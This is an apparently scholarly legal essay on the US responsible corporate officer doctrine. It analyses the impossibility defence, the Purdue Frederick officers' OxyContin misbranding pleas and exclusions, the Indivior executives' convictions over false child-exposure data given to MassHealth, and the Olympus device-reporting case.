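The judge in *Gel Spice* applied the same test to Barry Engel, who had a stronger defence than Starr. Everyone in the trade knew that imported spices could arrive contaminated. Engel's company had relied on DDT until the government banned it, and then tried poisoned bait, traps and glue boards. It used four outside exterminators between 1974 and 1979, each visiting every week or two. But inspectors kept finding dead and living rodents, neglected bait boxes and holes in the building. One hole, in a sliding door to the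 street, was there in March 1977 and still open in July. The judge decided that this was not extraordinary care and that Engel had not even raised a genuine issue of impossibility.

Engel complained that the government had never shown what else he should have done. The judge answered that the government did not have to show this until Engel had produced evidence of extraordinary care. The judge also noted that the warehouse looked far cleaner in the defence's own photographs, taken shortly before the trial. In *United States v. Gel Spice Company, Inc.* (1985), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, upheld the conviction partly because the company had passed several inspections before July 1976, which showed that prevention was possible. A good record before a violation, or a thorough clean-up after it, may therefore count against an officer who raises this defence.

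Engel received two years' probation and $10,000 in fines. He had also argued on appeal that extraordinary care was the wrong test, and that he needed only some evidence that he was powerless. The Second Circuit said he would lose under either test and did not decide which was right. The choice would matter if nothing could have kept the mice out, because Engel's test would protect an officer who never tried and Caffrey's would not.

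The trial judge in *Gel Spice* also held that companies cannot use the defence. He relied partly on *Wiesenfeld*, which is odd because the defendant that claimed to be powerless in that case was a company.

None of these cases ended in an acquittal for impossibility, but that does not show that the defence has never succeeded. The jury in *Hata* acquitted both defendants on two other counts, and juries do not give reasons. Few officers have tested the defence in court. *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* (Bentivoglio, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) found that prosecutions were rare in the three decades after *Park*, and that the few decisions to examine the doctrine closely were mostly about impossibility. Some officers with a good defence may never have been charged because, according to the government's account in the *Gel Spice* appeal, the FDA customarily let people present their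 side before it referred a case for prosecution.

### Four harder cases

All of these defendants were fighting common pests with well-known remedies, so their cases are a poor guide to less obvious failures. The eye-drop company with a plant in Ohio offers some harder cases.

When a worker with a grudge contaminates a sterile batch, *Starr* rules out the defence if the chief executive had been warned about the worker and had time to check, and probably also if ordinary precautions would have stopped him. But the judges called Marks's conduct in that case "by no means wholly unforeseeable", which suggests that the defence might be open when the act was wholly unforeseeable. If the worker had a clean record and defeated good locks, cameras and seals, the chief executive would have a serious argument. No court in these cases had to consider that argument, since Marks's sabotage consisted mostly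 of not cleaning.

**Concealment.** If the head of quality forges the sterility results and the chief executive believes them, neither her ignorance nor her trust in him is a defence. Under *Starr*, she is expected to allow for deliberate failures by subordinates, so a court would probably ask whether anyone outside his department ever checked the results. If she had sent samples to an independent laboratory and he had swapped those too, she could plausibly claim extraordinary care. A prosecutor can nearly always suggest another layer of checking, and the authorities do not establish how many are enough.

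The defence is strongest when the hazard is undetectable. If the drops contain a contaminant that no available test can find and nobody in the industry has reason to suspect, no amount of vigilance would have revealed it. *Hata* supports this, since the court stressed how commonplace the remedy was in that case. The outcome is less clear if the industry knows of the danger but cannot test for it. The government could repeat its argument from *Hata* that the officer should have stopped selling, which no court in these cases accepted or rejected. Under Caffrey's test, an officer who had skipped the ordinary tests might also lose, even though they would have found nothing.

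A chief executive might ask for a new sterile filling line and have the board refuse. Caffrey noted that an officer may always show that the position did not carry the power to prevent the violation, and the refusal is good evidence of that if only more money could have prevented it. But if she could have closed the old line or held back its batches, the refusal did not make her powerless. Acme's bylaws made Park's powers subject to his board, and he was still convicted. Her defence would be much stronger if the board had also ordered her to keep the old line running. None of these court decisions settles whether she would then have to disobey or resign. The directors might face more legal risk, since they had the power to pay for the new line and chose not to.

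## The Purdue Frederick officers, 2007 to the exclusion ruling

In May 2007 three senior executives of the Purdue Frederick Company, which sold the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misbranding it. They admitted only that they had held responsible positions while others at the company misled doctors about the drug. Because they pleaded guilty, no jury considered whether they could have prevented the fraud or how hard they had tried to. A judge fined each of them $5,000. The federal health department then barred them from its programmes for 12 years, which damaged their careers far more than the fine did.

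### What the company admitted

OxyContin is a tablet that slowly releases oxycodone, an opioid. The company's market research had shown that doctors were worried about addiction, abuse and side effects, according to the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Final Decision on Review of Administrative Law Judge Decisions* (2009). The company set out to reassure them. In *United States of America v. The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc* (2007), Chief Judge James Jones wrote that the company had admitted that, from December 1995 to June 2001, some supervisors and employees marketed OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than other pain medicines, "with the intent to defraud or mislead".

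They told some doctors and other health workers that the oxycodone was harder to extract for injection, though the company's own study had shown that a drug abuser could extract about 68% of it from a 10 mg tablet. They also said that patients could stop taking OxyContin abruptly without withdrawal symptoms and would not develop tolerance (the need for larger doses to get the same effect). Some claimed that it gave no "buzz" and that doctors could use it to "weed out" addicts. The company had no clinical studies showing that OxyContin was less addictive or less open to abuse, as a federal district court noted in *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2010), an early ruling in the officers' later lawsuit.

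The company taught its sales supervisors one of the false claims, that OxyContin kept the level of the drug in the blood steadier than fast-acting opioids did and so produced less euphoria and less abuse. Because the claim was part of supervisors' training, it probably did not originate with a rogue salesman. The HHS Departmental Appeals Board described a campaign that misled the company's own sales staff as well as doctors, and lasted five and a half years while sales rose more than tenfold.

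The company pleaded guilty to the felony of misbranding with intent to defraud or mislead. Prosecutors did not name the employees who committed the fraud.

### What the three officers admitted

Michael Friedman became chief operating officer during those years, and later chief executive. Howard Udell was the company's top lawyer, and Paul Goldenheim, a physician, ran its research and medical affairs. Each pleaded guilty to one misdemeanor and admitted, in words taken from *Park*, that he had the responsibility and authority to prevent the misbranding or promptly correct it. They did not admit that they knew about the false claims, and prosecutors did not accuse them of knowing. They agreed only that the court could rely on the company's account of the facts when it accepted their pleas.

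A trial might have been harder for the prosecution than the pleas suggest, at least against Udell and Goldenheim. Sales staff had made the false claims, and neither man ran sales. Like the vice-president in Texas who had no power over the eye-drop plant in Ohio, they could have argued that they had no authority over the people who broke the law. Goldenheim's lawyers came close to making this argument in the *Defense Memorandum Concerning Sentencing of Dr. Paul Goldenheim* when they called his liability "extremely minimal and even strained". But they also wrote that the regulatory compliance staff had reported to him. A jury could well have decided that a head of medical affairs and a chief lawyer each have the power to stop a false medical claim.

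The company agreed to pay about $600 million. It forfeited $276.1 million to the US government, paid $160 million to settle claims by federal and state health agencies, and set aside at least $130 million for private claims. The criminal fine was $500,000, the legal maximum and less than a thousandth of the total, so nearly all of the money came from negotiation rather than the Act's own penalties. The total was about a fifth of the almost $3 billion the company had taken in from OxyContin during the years of misbranding.

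Friedman agreed to pay $19 million, Udell $8 million and Goldenheim $7.5 million. The money went to a Virginia unit that investigates fraud against Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The officers were giving up company pay rather than paying fines, and they did not dispute that this pay consisted of bonuses related to OxyContin sales. Friedman's payment was 190 times the maximum fine he faced for the misdemeanor. Each man also received three years' probation and 400 hours of community service.

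### A close question

The plea agreements ruled out prison for the three officers. Jones could reject the agreements if he thought them too lenient. He could not add prison time and keep the other terms, because the prosecutors had promised to dismiss the whole case if he rejected any of the agreements. The prosecutors would then have had to decide whether to charge the company and the officers again.

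More than twenty possible victims spoke at the hearing, including people who said OxyContin had harmed them. Some objected that the agreements gave private victims too little. Jones replied that to order more compensation he would have to decide whether the misbranding had directly caused each person's loss, which could take years. Civil courts had already dismissed several claims because patients could not prove that link. Jones would have liked some of the money to pay for education and addiction treatment, but he did not think his preferences justified rejecting the agreements.

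The prosecutors did not seek prison because it would be unusual under the federal sentencing guidelines, and because they were convinced that a conviction based on strict liability would by itself send the drug industry a strong warning. The officers pointed to their clean records and charitable work. Goldenheim's lawyers argued that he did not deserve even probation, because the conviction had already ruined his name. They wrote that newspapers rarely explained that the conviction involved no personal wrongdoing, and that some had quoted people who called him a murderer.

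Jones was not entirely persuaded. He thought the potential damage from the misbranding was substantial, and he noted that the officers had chosen to take responsibility for the business and had received generous rewards from it. He called the question "a close one" but decided that prison was not appropriate because the government had not proved that the officers knew of the wrongdoing.

Under *Park*, the Purdue Frederick officers could be guilty without knowing of their company's violation, but the lack of proof that they knew kept them out of prison. Jones did not find that they were ignorant, only that nobody had proved they knew, and the prosecutors had not tried to prove it. Making knowledge relevant to the sentence but not to guilt is a sensible compromise, and it would have eased Cardozo's old doubt about jailing people for unintended offences. But it was one judge's view of one case,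 and the two egg company executives later went to prison without proof that they had known of their company's violation.

### Barred from the health programmes

The officers had settled the criminal case, but they could still face action by the Department of Health and Human Services. Its Inspector General, who polices fraud in federal health programmes, can exclude people from those programmes. The government will not pay for any item or service that an excluded person provides, orders or prescribes. Most drug companies depend on sales to patients whose bills the government pays, so they can hardly employ an excluded person. Gitterman (2013) records in *Executives Should Think Twice Before Accepting Pleas 'Relating to Fraud'* that people in the industry call exclusion the "economic death penalty".

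The Inspector General must exclude offenders for some crimes, including felonies related to health-care fraud, and may exclude them for others. One of the optional grounds is a conviction for a "misdemeanor relating to fraud" in connection with health care. Exclusion on this ground normally lasts three years, but the Inspector General can lengthen or shorten it for reasons listed in regulations.

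In March 2008 the Inspector General notified the three officers that he was excluding them for 20 years. He relied on the length of the misbranding, the financial loss and the harm to patients. He later reduced the exclusions to 15 years because the officers had helped the authorities fight OxyContin abuse. In January 2009 his office announced that an administrative law judge, who hears such disputes inside the department, had upheld the 15-year exclusions (HHS-OIG, 2009).

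The officers then appealed to the department's Appeals Board, which cut the exclusion period to 12 years. Its members accepted that abuse of OxyContin had done great harm, but they found no adequate evidence in the record that the false marketing had caused it. They pointed out that Jones had spoken only of "potential" damage.

The board was less patient with the officers' arguments about money. The rules treated any loss above $5,000 as a reason for a longer exclusion, and the officers said that nobody had proved a loss. They cited a company review of its sales notes, which found that staff had arguably made unsupported claims in only 0.2% of their sales calls. The board calculated that even 0.2% of the $160 million the company had paid to government health agencies was $320,000, far above the $5,000 threshold.

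The more important dispute was whether the officers were to blame. They argued that exclusion was meant to protect the programmes from untrustworthy people, and that excluding them could not do this because there was no evidence they had been even slightly at fault. The board answered that their guilty pleas were the evidence, because it treated a conviction under *Park* as proof of a culpable failure to act. It reasoned that if the officers had taken extraordinary care, they could have gone to trial and argued that they were powerless. Since they had pleaded guilty instead, they could not object that nobody had proved their fault.

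The board was right that the officers had given up their chance to show that they were powerless, but it inferred too much from the conviction. Even an unusually careful officer can be guilty under *Park*, so a guilty plea does not show whether an officer was lazy, unlucky or deceived.

The board's better argument, which did not depend on moral blame, was that "trustworthy" also means reliable. A health programme has good reason to be wary of managers who let a fraud run for more than five years, even if they were honest. That supports some period of exclusion, but it does not explain why the period should be 12 years.

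### Friedman v. Sebelius

The officers sued the department, lost in the district court in 2010, and appealed to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July 2012 a three-judge panel split two to one on each of the main questions, though not always with the same two judges in the majority.

The first question was whether the department could exclude the officers. The officers argued that a misdemeanor "relating to fraud" had to be a type of crime that shares the essential elements of fraud, including a guilty mind. Misdemeanor misbranding requires no guilty mind, so on their reading it could never qualify. The department replied that the facts of the particular case mattered, and that the officers' convictions were sufficiently connected to fraud because they rested on their company's fraud.

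In *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), Judge Douglas Ginsburg agreed with the department, and Chief Judge David Sentelle joined him on this point. Ginsburg began with the words "relating to", which courts usually read broadly. He noted that the same sentence covers misdemeanors relating to "other financial misconduct", which describes behaviour rather than naming a crime. Neighbouring provisions use similar phrases for factual connections, and he saw no reason to think Congress meant something different here.

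The officers also argued that the result was absurd. Under another part of the law, a person who carelessly submitted false claims to a health programme could not be excluded, while the officers themselves could be excluded for other people's lies. Ginsburg answered that the other provision also made a fine compulsory, and that Congress could reasonably demand more proof of fault for the heavier penalty.

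The officers' constitutional argument relied on *Morissette*, which described public welfare offences as minor. They said a career-ending ban did not fit that description. Ginsburg replied that exclusion is not a criminal punishment. In his view, the government may refuse to do business with senior officers who could have prevented a fraud against it but did not.

That answers the legal point, but someone who can no longer work in the industry may not care whether the ban was technically a punishment. Small penalties helped to justify convicting people without fault, and that justification looks weaker if the conviction also exposes them to a much larger loss outside the criminal sentence.

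Judge Stephen Williams dissented on the power to exclude. He objected that almost anything can be "related" to fraud, and asked whether a conviction for filing false environmental reports would be related to "financial misconduct". Nobody could tell, because the department relied on a "nexus", a loose connection, and never said what kind of connection was enough. He thought the context called for something close to the moral wrong of fraud. But he left open whether the officers could be excluded. He would have sent the case back for the department to choose a definition, which could have been as mild as culpable responsibility for a serious misstatement.

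Ginsburg had a good procedural reply, since the officers had never made that argument and accepted that they could be excluded if the facts of the case were what counted. He also saw nothing improper in leaving borderline cases for later. But Williams was right that the ruling gave other officers little guidance. The ruling also means that an executive's career may depend on an employee's state of mind rather than her own. Suppose two chief executives each know nothing about a misleading leaflet written by one of their salesmen. One salesman made an honest mistake, and the other lied. Both executives could be guilty of the same misdemeanor, but only the second has a conviction connected to fraud.

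Ginsburg and Williams formed the majority on the second question, the length of the exclusion. The board had defended the 12 years by citing earlier exclusions of 10 years or more. Ginsburg found that every one of those cases involved a compulsory exclusion, with a standard period of five years, and either a felony or a prison sentence for defrauding Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. The longest exclusion the board had ever approved on the ground used against the Purdue Frederick officers was four years. An agency may depart from its past decisions, but it must explain why. The judges did not say that 12 years was too long, only that the board had not even mentioned the departure, let alone explained it.

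Sentelle dissented on this part. He thought the statute allowed judges to ask only whether the board had enough evidence and had applied the law correctly, and that the board had met both tests. He also worried about the courts' workload, since the same standard of review governed thousands of Social Security cases.

Gitterman reports that the full court declined to rehear the case in November 2012 and that the district court returned it to the Inspector General on December 12. No later decision on the length of the exclusions seems to have been published. If the 12 years ran from the 2008 notices, they ended in 2020, so the officers may have been excluded for most or all of a period that the department never properly justified.

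### The effect on other executives

Fleder (2012) wrote in *D.C. Circuit Decides Case Involving Exclusion of Former Purdue Executives* that before this case, lawyers expected a client who pleaded guilty to the misdemeanor to receive a small fine and perhaps probation. The risk of exclusion meant they could no longer rely on that outcome. A prosecutor may be willing to promise no prison, but the health department decides on exclusion, and the FDA can separately ban people from parts of the drug business. Fleder doubted that a defendant could reliably settle with all three at once, and he expected more executives to refuse to plead guilty and go to trial instead.

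The Inspector General can also exclude executives who have no conviction of their own, under another section of the statute that covers the officers and managing employees of a convicted or excluded company. In 2010 he announced that he would presume in favour of exclusion when there was evidence that the officer knew or should have known of the misconduct. Without such evidence, he would weigh a list of factors. Showing that prevention was impossible, or that even extraordinary care had failed, would count in the officer's favour. The impossibility defence from *Park* can therefore reappear at this stage, but only as one factor among several.

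He used this power in November 2010 against Marc Hermelin, the former head of KV Pharmaceutical, four months before Hermelin pleaded guilty to any crime. He then proposed to exclude Howard Solomon of Forest Pharmaceuticals, whom nobody had charged, but dropped the proposal without explanation. The power reaches only people who still work for the company or have a stake in it, so an executive can escape it by resigning and selling that stake. The ground used against the Purdue Frederick officers depends on the person's own conviction, so resigning does not avoid it.

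### Too harsh or too lenient

Some critics thought the officers should never have been charged. Gurney, Shapiro and Mays, in *The Crime of Doing Nothing*, argued that prosecutors had traditionally used the misdemeanor against officers who were personally responsible for a violation, or who had been warned of it and failed to act. They found only 13 reported decisions in about fifty years in which the charge rested purely on an executive's position, and in most of those the executive had been warned. Drug companies had also settled large cases without charges against individuals. Warner-Lambert paid $430 million in 2004 over the marketing of an epilepsy drug, and none of its executives had to plead guilty.

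They wrote that the government had then changed course in "one recent case", demanding guilty pleas because the harm was so great and no longer because the executives had been warned. They did not name the case, but it was almost certainly this one. Howard Shapiro, one of the three writers, had represented Purdue Frederick in front of Jones, so he knew the case well and had an obvious interest in how people remembered it.

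Their best argument is that the size of a disaster is a poor guide to an officer's guilt, because a drug can do terrible harm for reasons unconnected with any violation. They imagined an asthma drug with a fatal side effect that nobody could have foreseen, and a district manager who had handed out a leaflet with an unsupported claim about how readily children took the medicine. The leaflet would make the chief executive guilty of misbranding, but the real reason for charging her would be public anger about the deaths. The Appeals Board's decision gives this argument some support, since even the board could not link the false marketing of OxyContin to the harm the drug had done.

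But the imaginary case is much more favorable to executives than the real one. Its district manager broke the company's rules, and the company dismissed him. At Purdue Frederick, the training material contained false claims about the danger that most worried the company's customers. An executive who did not notice this for more than five years may not have been dishonest, but better supervision would very likely have made a difference.

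Goldenheim's lawyers made a similar complaint and relied heavily on the statement of facts attached to the pleas. They wrote that it contained no evidence that he was careless or knew about the misbranding, and that the FDA had sent no warning letter about it. In *Park*, by contrast, the FDA had written to the company's president personally. The missing warning is a fair point, but the lack of such evidence in the statement proves much less, because prosecutors who had agreed to accept a plea without proof of fault had no reason to include any.

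Other critics thought the officers had escaped lightly. Their view gained support in May 2018, when Barry Meier reported in the *New York Times* that federal prosecutors had written a confidential memorandum in 2006 recommending felony charges against all three men, including conspiracy to defraud the United States. The prosecutors believed that the company had known of significant abuse of OxyContin soon after the drug went on sale in 1996 and had concealed it. Senior Justice Department officials did not support the felony charges, according to Meier's sources, and the case ended in the misdemeanor pleas.

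The memorandum gives the prosecution's view of its evidence. The officers never had a chance to answer it in court, so it does not prove that they were guilty of fraud. Knowing that people abused a drug is also different from knowing that salesmen were lying about it, although anyone who knew about the abuse had every reason to check what the salesmen were saying. The senior officials may have honestly thought the evidence too weak for a jury.

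But it does make the first criticism much less convincing. If the prosecutors were prepared to charge the officers with felonies, the misdemeanor was probably a compromise over disputed evidence rather than an attempt to punish people everyone believed innocent. Jones refused to send the officers to prison because the government had offered no proof that they knew of the wrongdoing, although its own prosecutors had argued privately that they could prove serious crimes. He also dismissed a suggestion that politics had produced a lenient deal, because he trusted the local prosecutors. That trust may have been justified, but the decision Meier described was made in Washington.

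The two criticisms cannot both be right about the same officers, and it is impossible to choose between them with confidence because the pleas left no public finding on whether the officers knew about the misbranding. An offence that does not require proof of fault suited both sides. The prosecutors got three convictions without risking a trial, and the officers avoided felony charges without admitting knowledge.

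### Purdue's later conviction

In 2007 the prosecutors had predicted a strong deterrent effect. In November 2020 Purdue Pharma, a sister company of Purdue Frederick that sold OxyContin, pleaded guilty to three felonies. It admitted that from May 2007, the month of the first pleas, until at least March 2017, it had conspired to obstruct the Drug Enforcement Administration, which polices the supply of controlled drugs. It had told the agency that it ran an effective programme to keep its opioids off the illegal market, while marketing them to more than 100 prescribers whom it had good reason to suspect. It also admitted conspiring to pay kickbacks. Prosecutors charged no executive in that case, although in the same year they obtained a responsible-officer plea from the chief executive of Indivior, another opioid company.

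The earlier convictions clearly did not reform Purdue. One reason may be that much of the punishment did not affect the business that continued. Purdue Frederick accepted a 25-year exclusion from the federal health programmes, but Purdue Pharma, which was not convicted in 2007, kept selling OxyContin to patients in those programmes. Of the three officers punished, at least two had already left their posts when Jones sentenced them.

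The case's effect on executives elsewhere is harder to judge. Nobody can count the false claims that a nervous chief executive stopped, and Goldenheim's lawyers were right that there is no reliable way to measure how much the misdemeanor improves compliance. Prosecutors charged none of Purdue's owners, the Sackler family, in 2007 or 2020, and the family eventually felt more pressure from civil lawsuits than from either prosecution. In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a settlement worth about $7.4 billion, most of it from the Sacklers, who also had to give up the company.

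## False safety information given to public agencies

Purdue Frederick's sales staff misled doctors, whereas an employee of Indivior, which sold an opioid medicine for treating addiction, sent false safety data to a state health agency. Two senior Indivior executives pleaded guilty in 2020 because they had not stopped her or promptly corrected the data. Prosecutors did not claim that anything was wrong with the medicine itself. They treated the data as part of the drug's labelling, so the Park doctrine can apply to officers whose company misinforms a public authority. The Act also directly prohibits filing false reports, but only for medical devices and tobacco products.

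### Three exposure rates

Indivior's medicines all contained buprenorphine, an opioid that eases withdrawal from stronger ones. Suboxone tablets, unlike Subutex tablets, also contained a substance that can bring on withdrawal if someone injects the drug. Both tablets were protected from competitors for seven years from 2002. As that protection ran out, the company developed Suboxone Film, a strip that dissolves in the mouth and comes in individual child-resistant pouches. The film arguably had patent protection, and once the FDA approved it in August 2010, the company promoted only the film.

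The most important customer was MassHealth, the Massachusetts Medicaid programme, which did more business in addiction drugs than any other. MassHealth restricted payment for the film because cheaper alternatives existed. Indivior hoped to persuade the programme to reverse this decision by arguing that the film was safer in homes with small children, who sometimes swallow a parent's medicine.

The company hired a monitoring service called RADARS to analyse reports from poison control centres. The charging document, the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Timothy Baxter* (2020), gives the Massachusetts figures that RADARS sent on 10 October 2012. For every 10,000 patients, there were 3.3 accidental exposures of children to Suboxone tablets, 2.7 to the film and 1.8 to tablets containing only buprenorphine, such as Subutex.

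Indivior's medical affairs manager asked RADARS whether she could "just add" the two tablet rates together. Her boss, global medical director Timothy Baxter, was copied and replied to her that the figures seemed to make the buprenorphine-only tablets look best. On 16 October she did the addition herself, told MassHealth that the film had the lowest rate in the state, and indicated that the calculation came from RADARS. She forwarded the email to Baxter, who did not reply.

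The sum of the rates, 5.1, is meaningless because the rate for all tablets together is an average, which must lie between 1.8 and 3.3. If more than about three-fifths of the tablet patients took Suboxone, that average would have been higher than the film's 2.7, and Indivior could honestly have said that tablets as a group were riskier. Even then, it could not honestly have called the film the safest product.

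In November the manager answered a follow-up question with a chart of national data that left out the buprenorphine-only tablets. The next month MassHealth announced that Suboxone patients living with children under six could have the film. Its pharmacy director, Paul Jeffrey, later testified that the child-exposure data was the "pivot point" of the decision, according to the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Dr. Timothy Baxter, DAB No. 3074* (2022). The announcement itself cited the national data rather than the false Massachusetts figures, so the October email's effect is hard to judge.

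### How an email became a label

The Act has no general offence of misleading a state health agency. Prosecutors charged Baxter and the chief executive, Shaun Thaxter, with causing the shipment of a misbranded drug. Their argument had five steps:

1. The email and the chart were "labelling". An FDA regulation gives that word a wide meaning, which includes letters, exhibits and literature that describe a drug, whether or not they physically accompany it.
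2. The labelling was false or misleading. The email gave a false ranking, and the chart omitted a material fact, which the Act also treats as misleading.
3. False labelling makes the drug misbranded, even if every strip in every pouch is exactly as it should be.
4. Indivior shipped the film across state lines while it was misbranded, which section 331(a) of the Act prohibits.
5. Each executive had the authority to prevent the false statements or promptly correct them and did not, so under *Park* he caused the violation.

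The first step is the boldest, because most people would not think of an email to one official as a label, and patients never saw it. A defendant could argue that the regulation stretches the Act's wording, which covers written matter "accompanying" a product. Thaxter and Baxter pleaded guilty, so they never put that argument to a jury.

The fourth step ties the crime to a product. If Indivior had sent the same false email about a medicine it never went on to sell, there would have been no misbranded shipment. The prosecution did not have to show that MassHealth believed the email or that any child was harmed.

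Indivior Solutions, a subsidiary of the company, pleaded guilty to a felony under one of the laws against knowing false statements, as the Department of Justice's *Indivior Solutions Sentenced To Pay $289 Million In Criminal Penalties* reports. The charge concerned what the company had told MassHealth, and prosecutors did not have to treat those statements as a label.

### What Thaxter did

Thaxter had much less to do with the false figures than Baxter, but he had helped to start the campaign. In January 2011 he learned that MassHealth might expand coverage of a rival drug that was not an opioid. He asked his staff for a "strategy to counter" it, and one of them proposed using the poison-centre data, according to a 2021 decision by HHS, the federal health department. He also tried and failed to meet Jeffrey. The medical affairs manager then secured a meeting and asked to go alone. Thaxter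 agreed that commercial staff should stay away and asked for Baxter and another medical executive to attend, but she went alone.

The strategy would have been legitimate if the data had supported it, and asking for it did not mean asking anyone to lie. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that the government did not allege that Thaxter personally took part in sending the false data. According to Claims Journal (2020), his lawyer said he was unaware of the misstatements at the time.

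In December 2015, about two years after the federal investigation began, Indivior sent MassHealth a correction that Thaxter had approved. He later told the FDA that he had learned of the misstatements only in 2015 and had promptly ordered the company to correct them. HHS found that the record did not show when he learned of them. The FDA replied in *Shaun Thaxter; Denial of Hearing; Final Debarment Order* (2023) that he could not now call the correction prompt, because he had admitted in his plea that he failed to correct the information promptly.

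*Park* gives officers a duty to look for violations as well as to fix the ones they hear about. Thaxter may have acted quickly once he knew of the false statements, but he could still have been three years late under that standard. Even an immediate correction would not have answered the charge that he failed to prevent them.

The FDA also argued that his conviction did not rest purely on strict liability, because he had admitted failing to prevent or correct the false information. This is unconvincing, because every officer convicted under *Park* is convicted for failing to prevent or correct a violation.

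### Two sentences from the same judge

In October 2020, Judge Jones, who had spared the Purdue Frederick officers prison in 2007, sentenced Thaxter to six months in prison, fined him $100,000 and ordered him to forfeit $500,000. Two months later he gave Baxter six months of home detention, a year's probation and a $100,000 fine.

On the published facts, Baxter seems to have deserved a heavier sentence than Thaxter. Baxter supervised the manager, had seen the real figures and had received the false email. Another employee noticed that the chart was missing a line and asked him whether others could use it that way too, since it "would make such a huge difference". Baxter replied that the chart was now published, "so nock [sic] yourself out!" The published facts don't show Thaxter to have been as closely involved in the deception. He had more power than Baxter, and a judge applying *Park* might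 reasonably hold the most powerful person most responsible, but the official announcements of the two sentences do not give Jones's reasons.

The contrast with 2007 is also hard to explain. Jones thought prison inappropriate then because the government had not proved that the officers knew of the wrongdoing. The charge Thaxter pleaded guilty to did not allege that he knew either, so a lack of such proof no longer seems to have been enough to keep an officer out of prison.

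Some of the circumstances had changed since 2007. The plea agreements then had ruled out prison, whereas Thaxter's left him facing up to a year. Thaxter had also asked for the campaign that went wrong, while the Purdue Frederick officers had admitted little more than their positions. At Thaxter's sentencing, Jones heard Jeffrey describe how the data had affected MassHealth's decision, whereas in 2007 Jones could speak only of "potential" damage. Ropes & Gray also suggested that investigators might have had unpublished evidence of closer involvement and that the misdemeanor might have been a negotiated compromise.

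### Baxter's challenge to his exclusion

The FDA then barred both men for five years from working for any company with an approved or pending drug application. HHS excluded Thaxter from the federal health programmes for ten years and Baxter for five. One of its two reasons for doubling the five-year minimum for Thaxter was that he had gone to prison.

HHS treated Baxter's and Thaxter's exclusions as mandatory, because the law requires at least five years' exclusion for anyone convicted of an offence "related to the delivery of an item or service" under Medicare or a state health programme. The Purdue Frederick officers' exclusions had been optional, under the clause on misdemeanors relating to fraud. Baxter pointed out this difference in his complaint, according to the Pink Sheet's *Former Indivior CMO Challenges HHS' Exclusion For 'Responsible Corporate Officer' Misdemeanor*.

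The Inspector General excluded Baxter in March 2021. Baxter sued, and the Inspector General withdrew the exclusion in May as part of a settlement. According to the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Dr. Tim Baxter, DAB CR6081* (2022), the Inspector General gave notice of a new exclusion that same month and imposed it in September. An administrative law judge, the Appeals Board and a federal district court all upheld the second exclusion.

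Baxter mainly argued on appeal that compulsory exclusion should depend on the legal definition of the crime rather than on what the offender did. The definition of the misbranding misdemeanor doesn't mention Medicaid, so on his reading it would not trigger compulsory exclusion. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, unanimously rejected this argument in April 2025. Judge Richardson wrote in *Timothy Baxter v. Robert Kennedy, Jr* (2025) that few crimes, if any, include delivery under a health programme in their definition, so on Baxter's reading the rule would cover almost nothing. He looked at the facts instead, and the false data was plainly part of an effort to get a Medicaid programme to pay for more of the film.

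Baxter also said that nobody had proved that any MassHealth patient received the film because of the misleading data. Richardson answered that the offence only had to be related to a delivery. He responded to the complaint that exclusion was too harsh for a crime without fault by saying, much as Ginsburg had in the Purdue Frederick case, that exclusion is a civil consequence. He added that the courts' suspicion of strict liability guides how they read criminal statutes but does not put a constitutional limit on penalties. Baxter's five-year exclusion had begun in October 2021, so most of it had passed by the time he lost.

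In 2007, Goldenheim's lawyers complained that newspapers treated a responsible-officer conviction as proof of personal wrongdoing. Even a careful judge can describe such a conviction as personal wrongdoing. Richardson's opinion begins by saying that "Baxter distributed misinformation to Massachusetts's Medicaid program", but a few pages later it says that he "didn't personally prepare or send the misleading data".

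The ruling makes misinforming a public health programme unusually risky for executives. If a company misleads a Medicaid agency about a drug to win coverage, the department must exclude an officer convicted of the misdemeanor for at least five years. If the company misleads only doctors, as Purdue Frederick's staff did, the department may treat exclusion as optional.

### An offence of bad reporting

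Two of the Act's paperwork offences concern reporting. Section 331(e) covers missing records and reports, including reports of injuries from medical devices, and section 331(q)(2) covers materially false or misleading reports about devices and tobacco products. Neither has a knowledge requirement, and section 333 does not exempt either from the ordinary misdemeanor, so both fall in the strict liability tier.

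Suppose a company that makes heart pumps must report injuries to the FDA, and its report lists four injured patients instead of fourteen because an analyst sorted a spreadsheet incorrectly. The error is surely material, so the company violates section 331(q)(2) by submitting the report, whether or not it ships another pump. Section 331 also prohibits "causing" the violation, so a chief executive with authority over the reporting department could be guilty under *Park* even though everyone involved was honest. She could still argue that even the highest care would not have prevented the mistake, but a prosecutor would ask why nobody had checked the total.

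The offence is narrower than misbranding in some ways. An error in a report has to be material, whereas a product is misbranded if its labelling is false "in any particular". Section 331(q)(2) would not have covered Indivior's email, because the film was a drug and the Act did not require the company to send MassHealth anything. Section 331(e) would not have covered it either, because it is about missing reports. The indirect route through labelling was probably the only way to use the Act's misdemeanor against Thaxter and Baxter.

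### Olympus and the missing reports

Prosecutors had a chance to use the reporting offences directly against Olympus Medical Systems, a Japanese maker of duodenoscopes, the flexible tubes that doctors pass down the throat to examine and treat the area around the top of the small intestine. In 2012, patients at three European hospitals caught infections connected to one model, including about 22 patients at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands.

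A manufacturer must report to the FDA when it learns of information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again, as the FDA Law Blog's *Failure to File Adverse Event Reports Results in Criminal Pleas* (2018) explains. If the manufacturer obtains further information, it must file a supplementary report. Olympus reported the Erasmus infections in May 2012. That summer it received an independent expert's findings that the device's tip had cracks and crevices that could harbour bacteria and were very hard to clean. The expert recommended an immediate investigation of all such devices. Olympus had 30 days to send the FDA a supplementary report but did not file one until 2015.

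Hisao Yabe headed the Olympus division responsible for these reports. In December 2018 he pleaded guilty to one misdemeanor, and the company pleaded guilty to three. The company paid $85 million, more than two and a half times its profit from the devices involved, according to the Department of Justice's *Olympus Medical Systems Corporation, Former Senior Executive Plead Guilty*. Yabe faced up to a year in prison, and the judge set his sentencing for March 2019.

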